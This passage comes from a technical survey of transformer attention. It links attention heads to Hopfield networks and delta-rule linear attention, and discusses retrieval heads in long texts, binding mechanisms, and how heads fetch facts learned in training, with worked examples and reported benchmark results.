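This is an attention-weighted average of keys rather than values. It becomes closer to a transformer when the query is replaced by $W_Q x_i$, each stored pattern by $W_K x_j$, and $\beta$ by $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. Multiplying the result by a matrix $M$ gives $\sum_j p_j\, M W_K x_j$. If the value matrix is $W_V = M W_K$, this equals the output of a head before its output matrix is applied.

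In a transformer, however, $W_V$ is learned without constraints. In the strict version, a value is a linear function of its key, so two positions with the same key must have the same value. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) and *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) limit the match further, to a single head whose projection matrices are all identity matrices.

### What exponential capacity requires

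For example, a softmax memory might store the value 10 under the key $(1, 0)$ and the value 20 under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they partly overlap. A query equal to the first key scores 1 against that key and 0.6 against the second. With $\beta = 10$, the softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and the head retrieves $0.982 \times 10 + 0.018 \times 20 \approx 10.2$.

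As a Hopfield network, the same memory would feed its output back in as the next query. The query would move from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.993, 0.014)$ and settle near $(0.992, 0.017)$, close to the stored key but not equal to it. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* describes this as a general property of softmax retrieval, in which the resting points only approach the stored patterns as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta$ below 5, the example has a single resting point at the average of the two keys, $(0.8, 0.4)$, so starting from either key leads to the same output. Ramsauer and colleagues call a resting point that averages a subset of similar patterns a metastable state.

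Their results on speed and accuracy therefore depend on separation. For key $k_i$, they define

$$\Delta_i = k_i \cdot k_i - \max_{j \neq i} k_i \cdot k_j$$

and prove that the retrieval error shrinks exponentially with $\beta\Delta_i$. One update is enough when this product is large. In the example, $\Delta_i$ is 0.4 and the bound on the error is about 0.10, while the actual error is 0.02.

The capacity theorem counts a pattern as stored if it has a region around it, separate from every other pattern's region, in which all starting points lead to one resting point. It assumes patterns drawn at random from a sphere of radius $K\sqrt{d-1}$. With probability $1-p$, the network can store at least

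$$N \ge \sqrt{p}\; c^{\,(d-1)/4}$$

of them, where $c$ depends mainly on $\beta K^2$. Ramsauer and colleagues give two worked cases with $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.001$. For $d = 20$ and $K = 3$, $c$ is 3.15, and the formula guarantees 7 patterns. For $d = 75$ and $K = 1$, $c$ is 1.37, which guarantees 10. Neither number is impressive, but the growth is. At $d = 128$ and $K = 3$, the guarantee is about $10^{14}$.

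Trained heads may not meet these assumptions. A key's score with itself is 171 in one worked case and 74 in the other. A 64-dimensional key would score about 8 with itself if its entries had a variance of 1, as Vaswani and colleagues assume. Keys from a real text aren't random, either. Keys for names resemble keys for other names, so $\Delta_i$ can be small when a head has to choose between similar candidates.

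Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, measures a different capacity: how many relations of the form "this token should attend to that one" the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can encode. These relations are in the parameters, whereas Ramsauer and colleagues count patterns that a text supplies. Adler proves that encoding $m'$ relations among $m$ items requires a total key dimension, added up over all heads, of at least the order of

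$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\log\frac{m^2}{m'},$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream. The idea is that more relations need more parameters to specify them, and each unit of key dimension brings a number of parameters proportional to $d_{\text{model}}$. So this capacity grows roughly in proportion to the size of the matrices, with nothing exponential about it.

Adler's analysis also suggests why models have many small heads. When there are more items than dimensions, the items' vectors overlap, and each relation a head encodes adds noise to the others. Splitting the same total key dimension among more heads leaves fewer relations in each. This helped even when each item had only one correct target, so the benefit didn't come from attending to several places at once. In single-layer experiments, accuracy rose abruptly near the predicted size, including in a full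 transformer block with GPT-2's embeddings. The theory doesn't cover composition between layers.

### Attention without the softmax

The softmax keeps the two keys apart in the example, but it forces the model to keep every key and value. Without it, the output of a head (omitting the output matrix) is

$$\sum_{j \le i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^\top\Big) q_i = S_i\, q_i, \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top.$$

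The model no longer needs the individual keys and values. It adds each product $v_i k_i^\top$ to a matrix of fixed size and retrieves information by multiplying that matrix by the query. For a head with 128-dimensional keys and values, the matrix has 16,384 numbers. A KV cache for the same head would reach that size after 64 tokens and keep growing.

This is linear attention. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that, apart from normalisation, it matches a design from the early 1990s in which one network with fixed parameters continually rewrites the connections of a second network. Researchers call the strengths of these connections "fast weights" because they change during use. A conventional recurrent network instead keeps its weights fixed after training and carries its memory in a vector. *Fast weight programming and linear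 transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) compares linear attention's matrix to synapses whose strength changes with experience and so serve as short-term memory.

In the example, the values are single numbers, so the matrix has one row. After both writes, it is

$$S = 10\,(1, 0) + 20\,(0.6, 0.8) = (22, 16).$$

Reading with the first key gives 22 instead of 10. The extra 12 is the second value multiplied by the overlap of 0.6, the same kind of crosstalk as in a classical Hopfield network. Many versions of linear attention divide by the sum of the scores, which would give $22/1.6 = 13.75$, still far from 10. If the second key were $(0, 1)$, perpendicular to the first, both reads would be exact. A space of $d_k$ dimensions has at most $d_k$ mutually perpendicular keys, so Schlag and colleagues conclude that errors become unavoidable once the model stores more associations than that.

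### The delta rule

Additive writing also can't replace anything. If the text later assigns the value 30 to the first key, the matrix becomes $(52, 16)$, and the first key returns 52. Schlag and colleagues therefore have the model check what a key already returns before writing to it:

1. Read the old value, $\bar{v} = Sk$.
2. Mix it with the new one, $v_{\text{new}} = \eta v + (1 - \eta)\bar{v}$. The write strength $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is something the model computes from the current token.
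3. Remove the old association and add the new one, $S \leftarrow S - \bar{v}k^\top + v_{\text{new}}k^\top$.

Substituting the second line into the third gives the delta rule:

$$S \leftarrow S + \eta\,(v - Sk)\,k^\top.$$

This is also one step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, on the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\lVert Sk - v\rVert^2$. If $k$ has length 1 and $\eta = 1$, looking up $k$ after the step returns exactly $v$.

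With a full step, the first write gives $S = (10, 0)$. The second key already returns 6, so the rule adds only the missing 14 and gets $S = (10, 0) + 14\,(0.6, 0.8) = (18.4, 11.2)$. The second key now returns 20, but the first returns 18.4, because correcting the value for one key changes what any overlapping key returns. The matrix $(10, 17.5)$ returns both values exactly, but the delta rule doesn't find it in a single pass.

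| Kind of memory | First key returns | Second key returns | First key, after storing 30 under it | Second key, after storing 30 under the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive matrix | 22 | 26 | 52 | 44 |
| Delta rule, full step | 18.4 | 20 | 30 | 27.0 |
| Softmax, scores multiplied by 10 | 10.2 | 19.8 | 20 | 20 |

Softmax attention reads the two original values most accurately, but it can't overwrite them. After the update, the cache holds two entries with the same key, and a query for that key returns the average of 10 and 30, plus a little of the third entry. Only the delta rule returns 30. In a real transformer, information about position or context in the keys could give the later entry most of the attention weight, but the delta rule doesn't need that information to replace the old value.

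### Decay gates and separate erase addresses

The delta rule leaves outdated content in place until the model writes to an overlapping key. Several newer designs add other ways to remove it. In the table below, $S$ is the matrix before the current token, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$, $D$, $\gamma$ and $e$ are quantities that the model computes from the token.

| Design | Matrix after the token | What it removes |
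|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S + vk^\top$ | Nothing |
| DeltaNet | $S(I - \eta kk^\top) + \eta vk^\top$ | What the current key returns |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha S(I - \eta kk^\top) + \eta vk^\top$ | Also, the same share of everything |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $SD(I - \eta kk^\top) + \eta vk^\top$ | Also, a different share for each coordinate of the keys |
| Erase-then-Delta Attention | $SD(I - \gamma ee^\top)(I - \eta kk^\top) + \eta vk^\top$ | Also, what a second address $e$ returns |

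A decay gate shrinks every stored value, including those the text still needs. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 at some token, the value returned by the second key in the example drops from 20 to 10. In *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), of the Qwen team, propose letting the model erase at one address and write at another. Suppose the 20 is out of date when the model stores 30 under the first key. Erasing fully at the second key turns $(18.4, 11.2)$ into $(6.4, -4.8)$, so the second key returns 0. Writing 30 then gives $(30, -4.8)$, and the second key returns 14.2, compared with 27.0 without the erasure. The 14.2 comes from the new value, because the keys overlap.

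Li, Zhang and colleagues trained models with each rule on 400 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The larger models have 25 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token.

| Rule | Average, 2.5 billion parameters | Average, 25 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention in every layer | 27.75 | Not tested |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.58 | 48.16 |
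| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 28.14 | Not tested |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 27.81 | 48.31 |
| Erase-then-Delta Attention | 28.44 | 49.38 |

(Gated DeltaNet-2 controls the strength of erasing and writing separately, but ties both to the current key.) The gains are small. Each score averages two evaluations of one trained model, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs. After further training on longer texts, the lead over Kimi Delta Attention in the larger models shrank to less than half a point. Every fourth layer in these models also used ordinary softmax attention, so the scores don't measure the matrix memories alone.

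Measurements inside the model are better evidence that it uses the extra address as intended. The erase address and the write key had an average absolute cosine of 0.105, compared with about 0.07 for random vectors of the same dimension, so the model hadn't learned to erase where it was already writing. In heads where the matrix decays very little, and old content would otherwise last longest, the separate erasure made up 69% of the total strength of the three removal mechanisms. But Kimi Delta Attention did better in a test of reading old values back with their original keys, so the added erasure doesn't always improve recall.

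Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, try to protect other memories by making each correction narrower. Their rule measures only how strongly the matrix associates the current key with the current value, $v^\top Sk$, and adjusts that one number:

$$S \leftarrow S - \eta\,(v^\top S k - c)\,v k^\top,$$

where $c$ is a target strength. An update changes the strength of another association only if both its key and its value overlap with the current ones. With ordinary delta updates, an overlap between the keys is enough.

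This protects the strength of each association, but a query can still retrieve other values along with the intended one. If the two values in the example were perpendicular vectors, reading with the first key would still return the first value plus 0.6 of the second, as with additive writing. If the text then gave the first key a new value perpendicular to its old one, the rule would remove nothing. Hartl and colleagues note that one key can hold several perpendicular values and that a read returns their sum.

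Hartl and colleagues' model had the best average on six language tests among models with 1.5 billion parameters and no softmax attention, scoring 59.7 against 58.1 for Kimi Delta Attention. It also did well at finding a unique sentence hidden in a long natural text. When the surrounding text repeated the same sentences, it found the target in 66% of cases at about 4,000 tokens and 12% at about 16,000, while Gated DeltaNet stayed above 99%. The researchers attribute the failure to residue that builds up under recurring keys.

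The choice of rule mattered less for recall than having some softmax attention. On six tests of recalling information from real documents, the pure matrix memories averaged between 28.4 and 30.3. Giving some layers softmax attention over the most recent 2,048 tokens raised scores by five to nine points.

Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, treat the two memories as complementary. The cache retrieves precisely but grows with the text, whereas a delta-rule matrix has a fixed size and can track some changing states that softmax attention can't, such as whether a count is odd or even. One of their designs passes entries to the matrix only when they become too old for the cache. They argue that giving both memories every token is better, because a matrix that receives only old entries can't help with the current computation.

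### Where trained heads depart from the theory

A Hopfield network recalls by repeating an update until its state stops changing, while an attention head updates only once. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update can be enough, but only for well-separated keys. Stacking layers doesn't repeat the same update, because each layer has its own matrices and reads a residual stream that other components have changed.

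A typical head also could not simply repeat its step by using its output as the next query. The output is a mixture of values, which a separate matrix produces, and values need not resemble keys or queries. In a Hopfield network, the stored patterns, the state and the output are all the same kind of vector, so recall can complete a damaged pattern. An induction head needs keys and values to differ, because it matches on one token and copies another.

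Trained heads also often don't settle on a single item. Ramsauer and colleagues used their theory to classify heads in trained transformers. They found that heads in the first layers mostly average over all positions, while those in higher layers mostly average over a subset, which they call a metastable state. A Hopfield network that returned such an average would have failed to recall the stored pattern, but in a transformer the average may be the right input for the next layer.

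The phrase "looked up by content" also needs some qualification. A head's matrices can learn to match things that aren't alike, as with the head that linked Ivory Coast to Zambia. The early head that copies the previous token in an induction circuit may match on position alone, which is close to using a numbered address. Most heads share the theory's single step of scoring every entry against a query and returning a weighted mixture, but not the settling process that gives a Hopfield network its error correction.

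### Induction heads and human recall

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, an influential psychological account of these tendencies in associative recall.

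CMR gives each moment a context vector that changes gradually as new words arrive:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + b\, t_i^{\text{in}}.$$

Here $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is the context retrieved by the current word, $b$ sets how fast the context drifts, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector's length at 1. During study, the model links each word with the context just before it by adding outer products of vectors to two matrices, the same kind of additive write as in linear attention. One matrix maps words to contexts, and the other maps contexts to words. During recall, a word retrieves its old context, which updates the current context. The updated context then retrieves words studied nearby.

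If every word brings a new, unrelated context and $b$ is 0.7, neighbouring contexts have a cosine of 0.71, and contexts two steps apart have a cosine of 0.51. Because of this overlap, the model is likely, but not certain, to recall a nearby word next. With $b = 1$, the contexts don't overlap, and the model repeats the list in its exact order. Li, Benna and colleagues found that setting $b$ to 0.7 during both study and recall gave a pattern like that of human participants.

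Li, Benna and colleagues then rewrote CMR as a pair of attention heads that use Q-composition. In the "Aunt Sally" example, an early head at the second "Aunt" would find the first "Aunt" and retrieve its position. A later head would use that position in its query to attend to the position after it. CMR does the same with a context vector in place of a position. Most induction heads described so far use K-composition instead, so the correspondence covers only one of the two known ways to build an induction head. It was also worked out for small, simplified transformers.

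They also looked for similar behaviour in GPT-2 small by giving it a sequence of random tokens twice. In the repeated sequence, they measured how an induction head's attention scores varied with distance from the current token's first occurrence. The scores were higher within two positions of that occurrence than four or more positions away, and higher after it than before it. People's recall shows the same two tendencies. In a wider set of language models, heads with this profile often appeared in the middle and late layers, and ablation suggested that they contribute to in-context learning.

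Some of this resemblance is expected, because a head that copies what followed an earlier token has to favour the position just after it. The weaker preference for other nearby positions is more informative, since exact copying doesn't require it. CMR is also easier to fit well because its settings can be adjusted to produce anything from loose, human-like recall to perfect repetition. The ablations show that these heads matter for prediction, but they can't show whether attending to other nearby positions is useful in itself or a by-product of how the model represents position.

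## How do heads find the right item in a long text?

When the answer to a question lies somewhere in a text of many thousands of tokens, some head at a late position has to attend to it. Researchers have studied which heads do this and what information they use to locate the answer.

### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a "needle in a haystack" test to look for the heads that find the right item. They inserted a sentence (the needle) at a random place in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. One needle was the claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

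For each token the model generated, they counted a head as copying if its highest attention weight fell on the same token inside the needle. If $N$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $C_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|C_h \cap N|}{|N|}.$$

A head that copies 4 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.4. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

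Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50, while masking random heads lowered it much less. The models' answers were still fluent, but the content was made up. With fewer heads masked, the answers often included part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. Masking also hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which a model keeps referring back to the question, but hardly affected answers that came directly from the model's parameters.

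The rule is an indirect test of copying because it uses only attention, not the OV circuit. The share of heads classed as retrieval heads also depends on the cut-off. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) used a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and tested five languages. They counted 183 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B (18%) as retrieval heads.

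### Other ways to pick the heads

A head could also help to find a passage without attending to the exact word that comes next. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by how much attention the question pays to the relevant passage:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\,\sum_{j \in D} a_{ij},$$

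where $Q$ is the set of positions in the question, $D$ the set of positions in the relevant passages, and $a_{ij}$ the head's attention weight. If a question has three tokens, and a head gives the passage 0.6 of its attention from one of them and nothing from the other two, it scores 0.2. The model doesn't have to generate an answer.

Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories to select heads in Llama-3.1-8B by their attention from the question. Only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying rule. Masking their 32 heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 selected by the copying rule did much less harm, even though Wu and colleagues had designed that rule around the same test. Attention from the question therefore seems to identify the important heads better than copying does.

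Patel and colleagues separated copying from retrieval by putting the needle in one language and asking for the answer in another. They then looked for heads that attended to the source word while the model wrote its translation. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 such heads for German were also among the top 15 copying heads. The cross-language heads were mostly in the middle layers, while 18 of the top 50 copying heads were in the last three layers. Masking 25 cross-language heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks by an average of 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 points for masking 25 copying heads. The questions and answers in these benchmarks were in the same language. One possible explanation is that heads in the middle layers retrieve the meaning of a passage, and heads in the late layers help to reproduce its exact words.

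Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, question whether a fixed set of heads does the retrieval. They applied the copying rule separately at each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. They measured the overlap between two sets of heads as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.28 between the heads active at consecutive steps, and 0.35 between the heads active at a step and the 20 heads with the highest average scores.

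The active heads do change, but less than these ratios suggest. Two sets together can't contain fewer heads than the larger one, so a ratio of 0.35 means that, on average, at least 7 of the 13 active heads were among the fixed 20. With a fixed list of 100 heads, the ratio can't exceed 0.13, because only 13 heads are active. The measured ratio was 0.12, so at least 12 of the 13 active heads came from the top 100 on average. Lin and colleagues concluded from the drop to 0.12 that the active heads don't simply rotate within a larger pool, but they appear to rotate mostly within about a tenth of the model's heads.

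Lin and colleagues also ran each step once to find the active heads, then masked those heads and ran the step again. Accuracy on the needle test collapsed, but it fell less when they masked a similar number of heads from the fixed list. Part of this gap is due to the design, because the procedure masks exactly the heads that attended to the right token at that step, while a fixed list includes some that were idle. Choosing heads afresh at each step had mixed practical benefits. When the researchers used five heads to select passages for multi-step questions, predicting the best heads at each step gave Llama-3.1-8B an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for fixed heads. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better, with 0.54 against 0.50.

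### A census of one model

All these studies start from a task and look for heads that help with it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) instead records what every head in Mistral-7B attends to in ordinary prose, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For all 1,024 heads at each of 102,400 query positions, Oskin sorted the attention into twelve operations according to which token received it.

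The census excludes attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention even though heads copy little from them. Sinks received 60% of all attention, and the table groups the remaining 40%.

| Where the attention went | Share, excluding sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Commas, articles and similar tokens at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
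| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |
| The token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, as in induction | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |

These proportions hardly changed with depth. In every group of layers, 48% to 57% of the attention went to the last 64 tokens, and distant content words received 18% or 19%. The share going to sinks varied far more, from 35–39% in layers 0 and 13 to 84% in layer 2.

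Very few heads did only one thing. Oskin classed 1 head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. In the median head, the most common operation made up only 23% of the attention outside the sinks. These results depend on how finely the operations are divided, since 191 heads counted as nearly pure when Oskin merged all kinds of nearby attention into one operation. Still, they suggest that a name such as "retrieval head" describes only what a head does in certain situations.

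The census found a small group of heads whose attention to distant tokens helps predict the next word. They attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the model often predicts the word that followed it there. Oskin chose 16 such heads using half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Thirteen heads appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22.

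A simple word-based predictor of the model's output improved by 1.6 percentage points when these heads chose which occurrence to copy from, and by just under 1 point when the best text-only rule chose it. For example, after "said the", the heads attended to a "the" hundreds of tokens earlier, in a phrase about a convict speaking to a sergeant, and so pointed to "sergeant". The heads therefore use more than the longest matching sequence of words. But Oskin didn't ablate any of them, so the census doesn't establish that their attention causes the output it predicts. It also covers only one model reading fiction.

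### What works as an address at long range

In the census, "distant" could mean as little as 65 tokens. To test much longer distances, Oskin hid a seven-digit code next to a label word in a long document, along with three decoys in the same format. Some questions used the label itself, while others described the labelled thing without using any content word from the passage, such as a question about "the pet" when the text mentions only "the cat".

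| Model and distance | Asked by label | Asked by description | Asked by description, 1,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens | 89% | 7% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | 94% | 9% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 128,000 tokens | 94% | 0% | 99% |

The models could interpret the descriptions, since they answered correctly when the passage was near. When it was far away, only the word itself still worked for finding it. Letting the model first write a name for the described thing raised the success rate from 11% to 69% in Mistral-7B and from 16% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B, presumably because the name then produced a matching query.

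A distant item's exact position barely mattered. These models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in each key by angles proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and distinguish neighbouring tokens, while others rotate so slowly that they barely change over thousands of tokens. In Mistral-7B, the 15 slowest of the 64 pairs contributed 59% of the score between a query and a distant key. When Oskin changed the stored positions so that every distant key had the same position, the model still found every needle.

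Oskin masked the passage so that only queries from a chosen point onwards could attend to it. With decoys present, Mistral-7B found the code in 75 of 81 cases if the passage became visible just before the label word in the question, and in none if it became visible just after. The match apparently happens while the model processes the label, several tokens before it writes the answer, so something must carry the result forward.

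### Pointers and addresses

Matching a word in the question doesn't always lead a head to the answer. Suppose the text is "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam" and the question is "Who loves jam?" A head can easily match "jam" with "jam", but the answer is at "Bob". The stream at "Bob" contains nothing about the word "jam", because the mask hides later words. An induction head doesn't help either, because it copies what followed "jam". The model has to record somehow that Bob and jam belong together, which researchers call binding.

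*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies binding in stories with two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, and Carla fills another with coffee. The model then has to say what Carla believes her container holds. The researchers found that the model does this with a mechanism they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag. One copy stays next to the content as its address, and the other goes, as a pointer, to the place where the model will need the content. The model then retrieves the content by matching the pointer to the address.

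In Llama-3-70B, the tags record order, such as "first character" or "second drink", and the model uses two lookbacks in a row:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the streams at the characters and containers hold their tags.
2. The model copies these tags to the position of the corresponding drink. In layers 33 to 38, the stream at "coffee" thus holds the tags for Carla and her container as an address, along with its own tag, "second drink".
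3. The question names Carla and her container, and the model copies their tags to the final position. By about layer 34, heads there have matched them with the address at "coffee" and retrieved the tag "second drink".
4. This tag now serves as a pointer. Between layers 52 and 56, heads match it with the same tag at "coffee" and copy the word itself.

A lookback combines Q-composition and K-composition, whereas standard induction needs only K-composition.

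The best evidence for the final step comes from activation patching. The researchers used a second story with new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, so that its answer was the first drink, "tea". They copied the vector at the final position of that run into the original run, where the answer was "coffee". When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either one. The vector in those layers therefore carried a reference to the first drink rather than the word "tea".

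The arrangement makes sense for a model that reads the text before the question. Because it can't work out every possible answer in advance, it stores addresses with content that may be useful later. However, the tests used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, and they covered only two characters at a time, so a tag only had to distinguish the first from the second.

### Three mechanisms for binding

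Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups such as "Ann loves pie". They found that models combine three kinds of pointer:

- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list. For "Who loves jam?", the pointer is "second group", which leads to "Bob".
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. For "What does Bob love?", it finds the food bound to "Bob". This works because "jam" comes after "Bob", so its stream can contain information about him. It can't work for "Who loves jam?"
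- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer from the answer back to itself. When the model reads the list, "Bob" leaves such a pointer in the stream at "jam". The word "jam" in the question retrieves the pointer, and the final position then uses it to attend to "Bob" and copy the name.

In normal text, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the vector at the final position from one text into another, choosing the texts so that each mechanism would predict a different word:

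| | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Source of the patched vector | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

If the patched vector carries "second group", the original run should now output "jam". If it carries "Ann", the output should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the output should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the output stays "tea".

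The outcome "pie" is ambiguous because the vector might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. Another version of the experiment therefore used a second text whose answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. Patching at the usual layer didn't make the model output "cod", but patching one layer later did. At the usual layer, the vector must have held a pointer that had no match in the original text.

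With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. The model relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, and on the lexical mechanism when it came last. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on the full set of ten.

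They summarised the mixture in a formula for the score of the candidate in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers select. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group. In one 2-billion-parameter model, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of the patched model, where 1 means identical. A formula that always chose $i_P$ scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by giving all groups equal probability. The full formula has a separate weight for each place in the list, so it can fit a lot of detail, but the researchers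 measured its score on combinations they had left out of the fitting.

### Losing track in the middle

In the middle of a list, the positional mechanism's pointer spreads in a bell curve over several neighbouring groups, and many wrong answers come from groups close to the right one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a group's place in the list from the model's vectors. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart, but the vectors for middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. The model apparently doesn't encode places such as ninth and tenth distinctly enough for a head to locate a group precisely by its place. It remains unclear why training produces this pattern.

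A blurred positional signal doesn't by itself cause an error. The 20% figure comes from runs in which the researchers made the mechanisms point to different items. When they made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the right answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this arrangement on longer texts by adding filler sentences between the groups, using a 2-billion-parameter model. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this could explain why models often use information less well when it is in the middle of a long text, an effect known as "lost in the middle". In Oskin's results, by contrast, words still worked as addresses over much longer distances. But the two studies used different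 models, and finding one of 4 labelled codes is easier than keeping 20 similar groups apart. Oskin also found that token position matters little at long range, but a group's place in the list is different from its token position, because a model can write "second group" into the stream like any other content, wherever the group is in the text.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *DYSCO* that the "lost in the middle" effect is weaker in recent models, but accuracy still falls as texts get longer. In one of their tests, a model follows a path through a long list of connections, with only one correct next step at each point. Qwen3-8B got more than 90% of single steps right with short lists, but only about 20% at 32,000 tokens. Its retrieval heads, which the researchers selected by the query-focused method, still ranked the right connection in the top 5% for most steps, but the attention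 weight they gave it fell sharply.

The softmax can produce this pattern. Suppose the right token scores 8 points higher than each of $n$ other tokens. Its attention weight is then

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-8}},$$

which is 0.75 for 1,000 other tokens and 0.09 for 30,000. The right token still ranks first, but the head's output now consists mostly of other values.

Ye and colleagues counteracted this dilution without retraining the model. At each step, they selected the tokens that the retrieval heads ranked highest and added $\log \beta$ to those tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies $e^{\text{score}}$ by $\beta$. In the example with 30,000 tokens, $\beta = 10$ would raise the weight from 0.09 to 0.50. The method improved results by up to a relative 25% on two benchmarks with texts of 128,000 tokens. Some errors therefore came from giving too little weight to tokens that the retrieval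 heads had already ranked highly. In other cases, the ranking itself may be too coarse, since the top 5% of 1,000 connections still includes 50 candidates.

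## How do heads fetch facts learned in training?

In the retrieval tests above, the answer was in the text. To continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", a model has to get the answer from its parameters. Attention heads still matter because the tower's name and the prediction are at different positions. Researchers divide such a prompt into a subject (the Eiffel Tower) and a relation (is in the city of), and call the answer an attribute.

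### Three steps from subject to answer

The best-known account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J, which has 28. Applied to the example, their account has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add attributes of the subject to the residual stream at its last token, "Tower". These might include "Paris", "iron" and "France".
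2. Information about the relation moves to the last position, "of".
3. Heads in later layers attend from "of" to "Tower" and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

The relation comes after "Tower", so the model's computation at "Tower" can't depend on which attribute will be needed. This may be why the first step brings up so many attributes.

To find out when information moves, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to certain other positions, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts it had completed correctly. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect came in earlier layers, whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. Information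 could have moved to another position before the blocked layers, so the method may miss some routes.

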